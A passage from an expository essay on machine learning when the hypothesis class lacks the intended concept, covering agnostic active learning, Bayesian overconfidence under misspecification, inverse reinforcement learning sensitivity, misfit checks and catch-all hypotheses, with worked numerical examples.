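Rare errors are even harder to notice. Suppose 010 and 011 together make up 2% of inputs and the other six are equally common. Rule b now has an error rate of 2%, and every other rule has an error rate of at least about 33%. A² can settle on b after about a hundred labels. One or two of these will probably be for 010 or 011, which the person labels "no" and b classifies as "yes". The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner learner would discard b after one such label, but A² keeps it, which is the right decision if the aim is a low average error. Once b is the only rule left, the disagreement region is empty and the learner stops asking for labels, even though it has seen evidence that b is not what the person meant.

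### Paying to abstain

Letting the learner abstain seems a natural way to handle these cases, since it could pass difficult inputs to a person. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy assign a loss of 1 to a mistake and slightly less than ½, say 0.49, to an abstention. They compare the learner's average loss with the error rate of the best hypothesis, which can't abstain. Their algorithm can get within ε of that error rate with a number of labels that grows only like log²(1/ε), provided θ stays bounded, and they place no limit on how badly the class is misspecified.

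The five rules show how abstaining can help when a concept is missing. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and a learner answers when rules a and b agree and abstains when they differ. It abstains on half of the inputs and is right on the rest, for an average loss of 0.245. This is lower than the loss of any rule in the class, because a and b together contain information that neither has alone. But when 010 and 011 make up only 2% of inputs, the same policy has an average loss of about 0.17, while following b has a loss of 0.02. A learner that minimizes average loss would follow b and get both rare inputs wrong.

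A predictor that can abstain may still be wrong when it does answer. In *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014) built an active learner that requests labels where such a predictor abstains. When the class may contain no correct hypothesis, they guarantee only that the predictor makes mistakes at most slightly more often than the best hypothesis in the class.

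Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm is impractical to run for most classes. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, designed one that is efficient, and Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, extended the approach to neural networks. Zhu and Nowak's learner uses functions that estimate the probability of a "yes" for each input. It keeps all the functions that fit the labels almost as well as the best one, and finds the highest and lowest probability they give to a new input. There are three possible results:

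- If the whole range is close to ½, the learner abstains.
- If the whole range is on one side of ½, it gives that answer without asking.
- Otherwise, it requests a label.

The learner therefore abstains when its functions all put the probability near ½. Zhu and Nowak regard this as an advantage, because the learner never wastes a person's time on easy inputs. But when all the functions give a wrong answer high probability, the range of their predictions is on one side of ½, so the learner neither abstains nor asks for a label.

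Their version for misspecified classes assumes that some function in the class is within κ of the true probability on every input, and its guarantee requires κ to be no larger than the target accuracy ε. If a person has a definite answer to every question, the true probability of a "yes" is always 0 or 1. If ε is 1%, some function must then give at least 0.99 to every input the person would accept and at most 0.01 to every other. Rounding that function's outputs to yes or no gives the intended concept, so the condition amounts to realizability. The class may slightly misjudge how noisy the labels are, but it must still contain the concept.

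### Rare inputs and inputs the learner creates

An average over D gives little weight to rare inputs, however important they are. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a tank in dim light. Misclassifying all of these photographs adds only 0.01 percentage points to a rule's error rate, which is negligible if ε is 1%. To make the guarantee sensitive to them, the designer would need an ε below 0.01%. If the best hypothesis is wrong 1% of the time, the ν²/ε² term would be more than 10,000, before multiplying by d and θ.

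A learner could try to find the important cases by inventing its own inputs. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies this for rules that divide inputs with a flat boundary, where one side may be much rarer than the other. If some rule in the class is correct, the learner can find the rare side with few queries by asking about extremely unusual points. Without that assumption, an exponentially small amount of noise can make the answers useless. The number of queries then includes a term of about 1/p or 1/ε, whichever is smaller, where p is the share of inputs on the rare side and ε is the target error. The 1/ε limit makes sense because a learner can ignore a side much rarer than ε and still meet its target.

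Zhang and Zhou offer a more direct remedy. They consider k separate input distributions and judge a hypothesis by its highest error rate on any of them, so a designer could give dim photographs their own distribution. This requires moderately more labels, since the main term grows with d + k rather than d times k. But the designer has to know which rare cases to separate out, and the class may still contain no good hypothesis. In the 2% example, if 010 and 011 have their own distribution and the other six inputs have another, rule b is wrong on all of the first group, so the learner rejects it. The best alternatives, a and always no, are each wrong on a third of the second group.

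The requirement that D stay fixed is a bigger problem for a system that acts on what it has learned, although some change is tolerable. Hanneke considers a new distribution under which every set of inputs is between λ and 1/λ times as likely as before. The disagreement coefficient then changes by a factor of at most 1/λ². If λ is 0.1, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%.

No such λ exists if the system creates inputs that had zero probability during training, such as the animatronic puppets in Soares's example. Inputs that were rare in training can also become common. Suppose an agent learned rule b when 010 and 011 made up 2% of inputs, and now tries to bring about whatever b labels "yes". If 010 is the easiest such input to produce, the agent may produce nothing else, and b's error rate would then rise from 2% to 100%. The original guarantee was correct for the training distribution,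 but it doesn't apply to the distribution the agent creates.

Some learners have guarantees that hold even when an adversary chooses the inputs, which covers inputs that result from the learner's own actions. KWIK learners have such a guarantee, and Zhu and Nowak prove a similar one for a variant of their algorithm, limiting both its excess errors and its requests for labels. Both guarantees assume realizability, which A² can do without only because it requires a fixed distribution.

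## Bayesian learners that grow certain of a wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability instead of keeping or discarding it. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before any data, and multiplies each one by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. If the hypotheses allow for noise, a single odd label no longer eliminates any of them. The learner can also ask for help whenever hypotheses that disagree each have a sizeable posterior probability.

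The posterior divides belief only among the hypotheses in the class. Any hypothesis outside the class has a prior probability of zero, and it stays at zero because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood. As data accumulates, a Bayesian learner whose class lacks the truth usually becomes very sure of a false hypothesis.

### Where the posterior ends up

Suppose observations come independently from a true distribution g, and a hypothesis h gives each outcome x the probability h(x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly h fits g:

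KL(g‖h) = the sum over all x of g(x) · ln(g(x)/h(x)).

It is zero when h equals g, and large when h gives a low probability to something that happens often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Each observation x adds ln(h₁(x)/h₂(x)) to the log-odds of h₁ against h₂. The average of this amount under g is KL(g‖h₂) − KL(g‖h₁), so after n observations the expected log-odds are

ln(prior odds) + n · (KL(g‖h₂) − KL(g‖h₁)).

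The prior contributes a fixed amount, but the second term keeps growing, so the hypothesis with the smallest divergence ends up with nearly all the probability. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) lists a 1966 paper by R. H. Berk among the works that established this result. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a version for much larger classes, including ones that no finite list of parameters can describe. The result is reassuring when the class contains g, because the closest hypothesis is then the true one.

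Now take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and a class that holds only the values 0.4 and 0.8. The divergences are

- for 0.4: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 nats
- for 0.8: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats.

If the learner starts with even odds, its expected log-odds after 500 tosses are about 11.8 in favour of 0.4, a false value. This corresponds to odds of roughly 130,000 to 1.

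Those odds are for exactly 300 heads. They vary a lot between runs, because replacing one tail with a head changes them by a factor of six. In a little over a quarter of runs, the learner sees enough extra heads to favour 0.8 instead. In about 85% of runs, it is at least 99% sure of one of the two false values. Low posterior uncertainty only means that one hypothesis fits the data much better than the others in the class.

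The hypothesis that wins may not be the more useful one. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a learner that believes 0.4 will bet on tails and lose 60% of the time, while one that believes 0.8 will bet on heads and lose 40% of the time. An agnostic learner that compared error rates would choose 0.8. Bayes' rule favours 0.4 because 0.8 gives tails a probability of only 0.2, which incurs a large logarithmic loss on the 40% of flips that land tails. Jewson reviews methods that replace the logarithm with a different measure of loss, which would let a designer target error rates directly. When the class is misspecified, different losses can favour different hypotheses, so the designer has to decide which kind of error matters.

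The learner also grows certain of a wrong rule in the five-rule example. Suppose it assumes that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 010 and 011 make up 2% of inputs, 100 random labels give rule b expected odds of about 10²⁹ to 1 over its nearest rival, although the person meant "a and b". If all eight inputs are equally likely, rules a and b fit equally well on average, but the posterior doesn't stay split between them because their log-odds drift at random. After 1,000 labels, a gap of about 49 nats is typical, which is more than 10²¹ to 1 in favour of whichever rule happened to fit the sample better.

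Misspecification also distorts a learner's estimates of its own uncertainty. Suppose a learner estimates an average and assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. The estimate still approaches the true average, but the learner's 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain that average only about 67% of the time. Jewson points out that more data gradually removes the influence of a bad prior but generally doesn't fix a bad model.

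### When Bayes misses even the best hypothesis

Convergence to the closest hypothesis is not guaranteed either. When the class contains the truth, the standard requirement for convergence is roughly that the prior gives some probability to hypotheses near the truth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the corresponding requirement isn't enough for a misspecified class. Grünwald and van Ommen found that convergence can fail even in linear regression (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014).

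Their learner predicts a number y from up to 50 predictors. It averages over a series of models, starting with one that uses no predictors and adding one predictor each time. Every model assumes that the noise in y has the same variance everywhere. The researchers broke this assumption by tossing a fair coin for each data point. On tails, y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. On heads, y and all the predictors were exactly zero.

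The class contained the correct regression function. The hypothesis with the right four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40 had the smallest KL divergence and made the best predictions, and its variance equaled its average squared error. Only its noise model was wrong. The zero points also look harmless, because they fit that function perfectly.

Yet standard Bayesian inference favoured models with far too many predictors, predicted badly, and overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. When the noise assumption was true, it performed very well and the extra predictors did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with unlimited predictors, but they are extrapolating from experiments. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that such a failure can happen in a more artificial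 classification problem.

The problem comes from averaging over hypotheses. At a zero point, the coefficients have no effect, so hypotheses with very different coefficients predict nearly the same value. Elsewhere their predictions differ, which spreads out the average. The average therefore behaves as if the noise were small at zero and large elsewhere, a pattern that no single hypothesis in the class can express. Bayes' rule favors such averages because they make the data more probable, even though the predicted values of y get worse.

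Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. The SafeBayes algorithm tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the expected loss from predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn from the current posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. Because it scores hypotheses one at a time, it doesn't reward a posterior whose hypotheses predict badly alone but well when averaged. The usual Bayesian method of choosing η doesn't work, because it scores the average and picks a value near 1.

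With the wrong noise model, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points as with the right one. That is about the best it could do, since half of the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. The researchers call their data "evilly chosen" and say someone still needs to study whether real data cause the same problem.

SafeBayes can correct a learner that has missed the best hypothesis in its class, but it can't add a hypothesis that the class lacks. In the coin example, a learning rate of 0.4 (roughly what SafeBayes chose in one of the regression examples) reduces the odds after 500 tosses to about 110 to 1, down from 130,000 to 1. The odds still reach 130,000 to 1 after 1,250 tosses.

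### Choosing questions with the wrong model

A Bayesian learner that can ask questions often picks the one with the highest expected information gain. For a question ξ with possible answers y, and hypotheses θ, this is

EIG(ξ) = E[ln p(y | θ, ξ) − ln p(y | ξ)],

which is how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about θ. The expectation runs over the answers that the learner's own model predicts. As Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, point out, such a learner relies on its model twice, first to choose the question and then to interpret the answer. If it is already certain of rule b, it expects to gain almost nothing from any question, including the ones that would show b to be wrong.

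A Bayesian learner that chooses which inputs to ask about can also choose the wrong ones. In one experiment, the truth is the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², but the learner can only fit straight lines, and the test inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 4. If the noise is constant, the learner always expects to learn most from an input at one end of the range, where it is least certain of the line's height. Suppose it asks only at the two ends. The true values are −15 at x = −4 and 1 at x = 4, so it settles on the line y = −7 + 2x. This line is off by 8 in the middle of the range but exactly right at both ends. Every further answer will agree with it, apart from noise, so the learner never gets evidence that the truth is curved.

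Tang and colleagues split the error of such a learner into three parts. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the best function in the class for the test inputs, and f̂ the function the learner ends up with. Averaged over the test inputs, the squared error is

E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first term is misspecification bias, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second, estimation bias, is the error added by missing the best function in the class. The third, amplification, is positive when the two kinds of error tend to point in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel. In the straight-line calculation, the terms are 5.7, 28.4 and 0, so asking only at the ends makes the error six times as large as it has to be.

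R-I and R-IDeA are two new methods proposed for choosing questions. R-I multiplies the expected information gain by a factor that favours questions resembling the test inputs. R-IDeA is also designed to exploit cancellation. It trains a second function to fit the same answers while staying some distance from f̂, then favours inputs where the two functions are far apart. The theory behind this last step is weak, because a large gap doesn't reveal the direction of the errors. For example, if the truth is 0, the best function in the class gives 1 and the learner's function gives −10, the gap is large but the product in the third term is negative. The theorem meant to justify this step requires a positive product at every such input.

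They tested both rules in three settings:

| Task | Truth | Learner's model | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve | Quadratic | Straight line | 10 |
| Locating two sound sources | Background level 0.4, source strength 0.4 | Background level 0.1, source strength 1 | 30 |
| Predicting a drug's concentration in blood | One absorption rate | Two absorption rates | 10 |

R-IDeA had the lowest error in the main comparison for each task. Over 20 runs of the curve-fitting task, R-IDeA did better than choosing queries at random, and ordinary information gain did worse. R-IDeA's advantage shrank when the true function included an added cubic term. When the model was correct, all the methods reached similar errors on this task.

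The improvement in curve fitting can't have come from the third term, which is always zero when the class contains every straight line. R-IDeA must have reduced the estimation bias, possibly just by spreading out its questions. The results also depend on two settings the designer must choose. With some values, R-IDeA did worse than random questions on the sound and drug tasks, and Tang and colleagues have no systematic way to choose the settings. A designer could compare settings by collecting answers to randomly chosen questions, but that uses up some of the labels that careful selection was meant to save. Random questions are hard to beat when the model may be wrong, because they don't depend on the model.

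### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer what a person wants from what they do. It represents the person's goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step they might take. To infer rewards from actions, the learner also needs a behavioural model. This model might assume that people always take the best available action, or that the probability of an action rises exponentially with how good it is (Boltzmann rationality).

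The learner can therefore go wrong in two ways. Suppose a woman walks to work by a long route. If she doesn't know about the shortcut, a learner that assumes she acts optimally may conclude that she dislikes it. The learner's model of her behaviour is then wrong, though its hypothesis class may contain her real goal of getting to work quickly. If she is instead avoiding a dog, and no reward function in the class can refer to dogs, her goal is missing from the class. The robot that could not represent distance from people had this second problem.

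Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, isolate the effect of a wrong behavioural model. They assume that the learner's set includes the true reward function and that the learner knows the exact probability that the person takes each action in every situation. The errors they find therefore cannot come from a missing reward function or a shortage of data.

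They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rank all possible policies, or ways of behaving, in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved three main negative results:

- If the learner's behavioural model is continuous, as Boltzmann rationality is, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can put the inferred reward almost the maximum distance from the true one.
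- If the learner is wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the mistake.
- The same is true if it is wrong about how actions affect the world.

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour for a reward of 0. A second reward function adds 900 to the first step of the detour and subtracts 1,000 from the second. If she values a reward one step away at 0.9 times its face value, these changes cancel, and she behaves the same way under both functions. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.89 will therefore infer the same thing in either case. But at 0.89, the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10 under the second function, which makes it better than the direct route, while under the first function the direct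 route is still better. The learner's inference must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two functions.

Mistakes about the world can reverse a goal. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where someone who tries to move right slips diagonally two-thirds of the time. One reward function gives +1 for any move that goes right, including diagonally, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1 for trying to move right. If moving left earns the opposite rewards, both functions lead to identical behaviour on this grid. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

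Some mistakes are harmless. For example, the Boltzmann model has a temperature parameter that sets how random people's choices are, and a learner that gets only this parameter wrong still ranks policies correctly.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. One badly behaved pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, and a bonus of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000 would be an unusual preference. Learning the behavioural model along with the reward doesn't easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner can't recover both from one data set just by preferring the simplest combination.

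Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might remove the worst pairs, but note that the set must still contain the true one. Adding reward functions makes the set more likely to contain the true one, but it also gives a learner with the wrong behavioural model more false reward functions that fit what it sees.

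## Noticing that none of the hypotheses fits

Agnostic and Bayesian learners rank their hypotheses against each other, but the best one can still be wrong. To discover this, a learner has to check whether any of them fits the data, not just which fits best. It might receive a label that contradicts all of them, or find that its data would be extremely unlikely even if the best one were true. Either way, it needs data that could show the hypotheses are wrong, and a learner that chooses its own questions may never collect any.

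### Random audits

An empty version space is the clearest sign of a missing concept, provided every label is truthful. A learner that requests labels only where its yes/no hypotheses disagree will never empty its version space, so it also has to request some labels where they agree.

Suppose the learner in the five-rule example has only rule b left but still picks one of the eight inputs at random and asks the person about it. If it picks 010 or 011, the person answers "no", which contradicts b and empties the version space. Rule b is right about the other six inputs, so asking about one of those would not show that b is wrong.

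More generally, suppose false unanimity covers a share p of inputs. Each random audit misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent audits find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs with false unanimity | Chance of finding it in 10 audits | In 100 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | almost 100% | 11 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
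| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 29,956 |

When p is small, a 95% chance of finding an error takes about 3/p audits, whatever the size of the hypothesis class. This is manageable when errors are common. Dasgupta's cut-off example took about twenty well-chosen labels, and adding 299 audits would still leave the total below 320. But when errors are rare, the number grows quickly. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a tank in dim light, the person would have to check nearly 30,000 photographs.

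Audits also pick up the person's mistakes. If she mislabels 1% of inputs at random, 299 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, which could empty the version space even if the class contains the right concept. Asking her again about any surprising label helps, because she will rarely make the same careless mistake twice.

The arithmetic holds only for the inputs the learner samples, which may not include those an agent later creates. For the agent that produces only 010, auditing its planned outcomes would be better. The first audit would reveal the error, provided the person can judge a plan correctly.

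### Would the best hypothesis produce these data?

A learner whose hypotheses assign probabilities rarely sees data that contradict them outright, because the hypotheses give almost every outcome some probability. A low likelihood alone doesn't show that a hypothesis is wrong either. Any particular sequence of 500 coin tosses with 300 heads has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶, even under the correct hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The learner has to compare the real data with data that the hypothesis would generate.

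A posterior predictive check makes this comparison. The learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates a data set as large as the real one, and computes a summary of it, such as the number of heads. After many repetitions, it calculates how often the simulated summary was at least as large as the real one. *bayesics* (2026), which describes a statistics package for the programming language R, explains that this share should be near 0.5. A share below 0.05 or above 0.95 means the model is inconsistent with that feature of the data.

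After 300 heads in 500 tosses, the coin learner from earlier is nearly certain of the false value 0.4, favouring it by roughly 130,000 to 1. But if 0.4 were correct, about 200 heads would be expected, and the chance of 300 or more would be below 1 in 10¹⁸, so the hypothesis clearly fails the check.

A check can only detect a misfit that shows up in the summary the designer chose. If the coin instead repeated the cycle heads, heads, tails, tails, tails, it would land heads exactly 200 times in 500, and the same check would pass. A designer who thought to look at the longest run of heads would detect the cycle, because that run never exceeds two, whereas 500 independent tosses with the same bias usually include a run of at least five.

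An adjustable noise level can also hide a missing concept. Suppose rule b is wrong on 2% of inputs, and the learner estimates the rate of labelling errors from its data. Its estimate will be about 2%, so the number of labels that contradict b will look normal. The errors will look suspicious only if the learner checks which inputs they fall on, because they are all on 010 or 011. This check is easy with eight possible inputs, but photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a designer would need some idea of which ones to group together.

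A check can only find a misfit that shows up in the data. The straight-line learner that sampled only the two ends of its range would therefore pass, because a straight line can fit both ends even if the target curves between them.

Some recent tests are for scientific simulators, which can generate data but often provide no formula for its probability. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests first checking whether the real data fall within the range of the simulated data, though this can miss subtler discrepancies. A more thorough test is to train a model to estimate how probable any data set is under the simulator, then check whether the estimate for the real data is exceptionally low.

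Such tests need an alarm threshold. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) sets it so that a chosen share of held-out simulations trigger false alarms. In its experiments, small amounts of contamination stayed below the threshold, and the method did not correct for them.

*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) uses disagreement among several neural networks as a sign that no hypothesis fits the data. In its example, the model assumed a flat signal but the data contained a bump. A standard chi-squared test, which measures how far the data fall from the best-fitting model, would have been about as sensitive, and the paper recommends it as a first check that takes less computation. Disagreement revealed the missing hypothesis in this case because networks can respond differently to data unlike anything in their training, but they are not guaranteed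 to do so.

A failed check also doesn't identify what is missing. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed check may give little guidance on building a better model. Jewson describes another approach, sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the model slightly and sees whether the conclusions change. The informal version has the same weakness as adding a few more hypotheses, because analysts try whichever alternatives come to mind. Passing all these tests doesn't prove the model is right, and Jewson notes that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

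### Estimating confidence along with the goal

Andreea Bobu and colleagues built a misfit test into a robot that learns what people want. They first applied it to physical corrections, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, and later to full demonstrations, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

The robot's hypotheses are objectives, each a list of weights θ on features such as distance from a laptop. Each θ gives every path x a cost C_θ(x), and the robot uses the Boltzmann model, which makes low-cost paths more likely:

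P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(x)).

Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher β means less random choices. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown and update a joint belief about θ and β:

new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β).

For example, suppose a person can choose among three paths that have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some θ. If β is 0, each path has a probability of one third. If β is 3, the lowest-cost path has a probability of 95% and the highest-cost path about 0.2%. Choosing the lowest-cost path is therefore evidence for a high β, and choosing the highest-cost path is evidence for a β near 0. If a person's path has a high cost under every θ, the most probable β will be low for every θ. The robot can flag a possible misfit when all of these β values are below a set threshold. It must keep the size of θ fixed, because doubling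 all the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities.

Twelve people took part in the demonstration tests. Each guided a robot arm, which held a coffee cup, from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 possible objectives, each a different combination of weights on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

The robot responded to both kinds of demonstration as the researchers wanted. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's objectives could express, the robot's belief spread over all the objectives at low values of β.

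The researchers repeated the second test from a different starting position. Some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body now also kept it away from the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these demonstrations, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants moved the cup directly, regardless of the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. Its confidence was also low when it used all 12 demonstrations together, although it slightly favored the laptop objective. The flag therefore depended on whether some people happened to move in a way that distinguished the two goals.

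In another test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot could represent. The best path under its cost formula takes the cup straight down and then along just above the table, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore didn't clearly identify the goal, though all 12 together did. Low confidence can mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people move, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing goal.

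Joint inference was too slow for corrections that the robot had to interpret as it moved. The researchers instead estimated β from wasted effort. If u is the person's push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, the estimate in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* is

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push it straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm also drops a little, most of her effort did nothing for table distance, so β is low. The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, using examples where the researchers knew the answer, and learns less from a push it can't explain. In a test with 12 more people, explainable pushes had significantly higher estimates of β (p = 0.0017).

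In the main user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. Each participant tried both the new method and one with a fixed β, on tasks where the robot could represent the relevant feature and tasks where it couldn't. Participants saw the desired path first, so they were all teaching the same goal. The researchers measured regret, the difference in feature values between the desired path and the robot's actual path.

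The new method had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), with no detectable difference when it was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning, but no significant improvement in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense, because the robot avoided learning the wrong lesson but still couldn't learn the right one without a new feature, perhaps from the person.

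The study was small, with simple tasks and few features. According to Bobu and colleagues, the main limitation is that a misspecified robot may still explain a person's input fairly well and mistake the remaining misfit for noise. This is more likely with an expressive hypothesis class, because it may contain a different explanation for each input. The robot then needs enough varied inputs that no single hypothesis can explain them all.

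Suppose, for example, that the person labels 111 "yes" and 100, 010 and 001 "no". Each label fits at least three of the five rules, and any three of the labels together fit at least one rule, but no rule fits all four. A learner that judged each label separately, or had seen only three of them, would find nothing wrong.

### None of the above

A Bayesian could instead add a hypothesis that all the others are false, which philosophers call the catch-all. In a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard replied by asking how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Without an answer, the learner can't update the catch-all's probability or calculate absolute probabilities for the other hypotheses.

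Any definite answer turns the catch-all into an ordinary hypothesis with gaps. Suppose the coin learner gives 1% of its prior to a catch-all under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each possible number of heads in 500 tosses then has a probability of 1/501. After 300 heads, the catch-all beats the 0.4 hypothesis by more than 10¹⁴ to 1, so the learner notices its mistake. But if the coin follows the repeating cycle and lands heads 200 times, the evidence favours 0.4 over the catch-all by about 18 to 1, and the learner becomes more confident in a hypothesis that is wrong about how the coin works.

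A vaguer catch-all may never become the most probable hypothesis. Suppose the five-rule learner assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, and its catch-all gives each label a probability of ½. If rule b is wrong on 25 of 100 labels, the evidence still favours b over the catch-all by about 47 to 1.

Dennis Lindley, also in the discussion, was content to treat every posterior as conditional on nobody having thought of something new. Barnard objected that such probabilities aren't comparable. If two pennies each have a one-third chance of being fair, those chances may not mean the same thing if they were calculated from different lists of alternatives. So a learner's 99% confidence within a narrow hypothesis class may be much weaker evidence than 99% confidence within a broad one.

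The catch-all also needs a prior. Savage thought that its probability would usually be very small, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to doubt this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he accepts that today's theories are better confirmed than any rivals scientists have developed, but argues from the history of science that there are probably well-confirmed alternatives nobody has conceived. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* connects this argument to eliminative inference, which supports one explanation by ruling out the other plausible ones, as a version-space learner does.

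Philip Kitcher replies that scientists should wait for an actual rival before they lose confidence in a theory. This is reasonable when a rival is hard to construct, but less reasonable for a learner whose hypothesis class is deliberately small. In the five-rule example, four labels eliminated every rule except b, but 16 yes/no functions fit those labels, and 15 of them are outside the class.

In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed "open-minded Bayesianism", which leaves the catch-all's probability unspecified. One version keeps the catch-all's prior and likelihood in the equations as symbols without values. Another version omits them and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses. In both, the learner can compare its existing hypotheses and add new ones.

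Their example is a food inspector who expects 1% of dishes from a clean kitchen to carry salmonella, and 20% from a dirty one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. If she started with even odds, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. But a dirty kitchen would produce five positives only once in 3,125 tries, so she suspects that her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give a positive result, so if she gives this new hypothesis the same prior as the others, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

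Adding hypotheses after seeing the data can also mislead the learner. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that the proposed versions of open-minded Bayesianism lose a standard Bayesian guarantee, so the learner may never converge on the true hypothesis even after someone adds it. This can happen when people keep adding hypotheses made to fit past data. After ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, someone could propose that this exact sequence had to happen. That hypothesis makes the ten tosses 1,024 times more probable than the true hypothesis does, and if the next toss refutes it, someone can propose another.

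Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no credit for explaining old data. Under that rule, the inspector's five positive tests wouldn't count in favour of the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. If she gave that hypothesis 1% of her current belief, she would need three more positive tests before it became the most probable. Neither proposal includes a method for deciding when to look for a new hypothesis or for coming up with one.

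## What a richer hypothesis class buys and costs

If a learner's class lacks the intended concept, adding hypotheses can fix this, but more hypotheses will then fit the same labels. The learner has to ask more questions or find some other way to choose among them.

### From five rules to 256

In the five-rule example, the learner settled on rule b because its class lacked the intended concept, "a and b". Suppose the class also includes "a and b", "a and c" and "b and c". Four rules then fit the original four labels (yes for 111, no for 000, 001 and 100): b and the three conjunctions. If 011 arrives next, the learner asks about it, because b and "b and c" give yes while the other two give no. The person answers no. The learner then asks about 101, and the person again answers no, which eliminates "a and c". After six labels only "a and b" remains, and it is right about all eight inputs.

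This class still misses most concepts. If the person had meant "a or b", her answers to the original four inputs would have left only rule a, which is wrong on 010 and 011. A designer could admit all 38 yes/no functions that depend on at most two of the three features. That class includes "a or b" but not "at least two of the three". If the person meant the latter, the learner could end up with "b and c", which is wrong on 101 and 110.

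Only the class of all 256 functions of three features guarantees realizability. After the learner has seen labels for n different inputs, 2^(8−n) of these functions remain. Half of them output yes on any given unlabelled input, because each function can be paired with another that differs only on that input. The remaining functions therefore never all give the same wrong answer, but the learner has to ask about every input.

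| Rules in the class | Labels requested for "a and b" | Final errors | A concept the class misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | "a and b" |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | "a or b" |
| 38 | 6 | 0 | "at least two of the three" |
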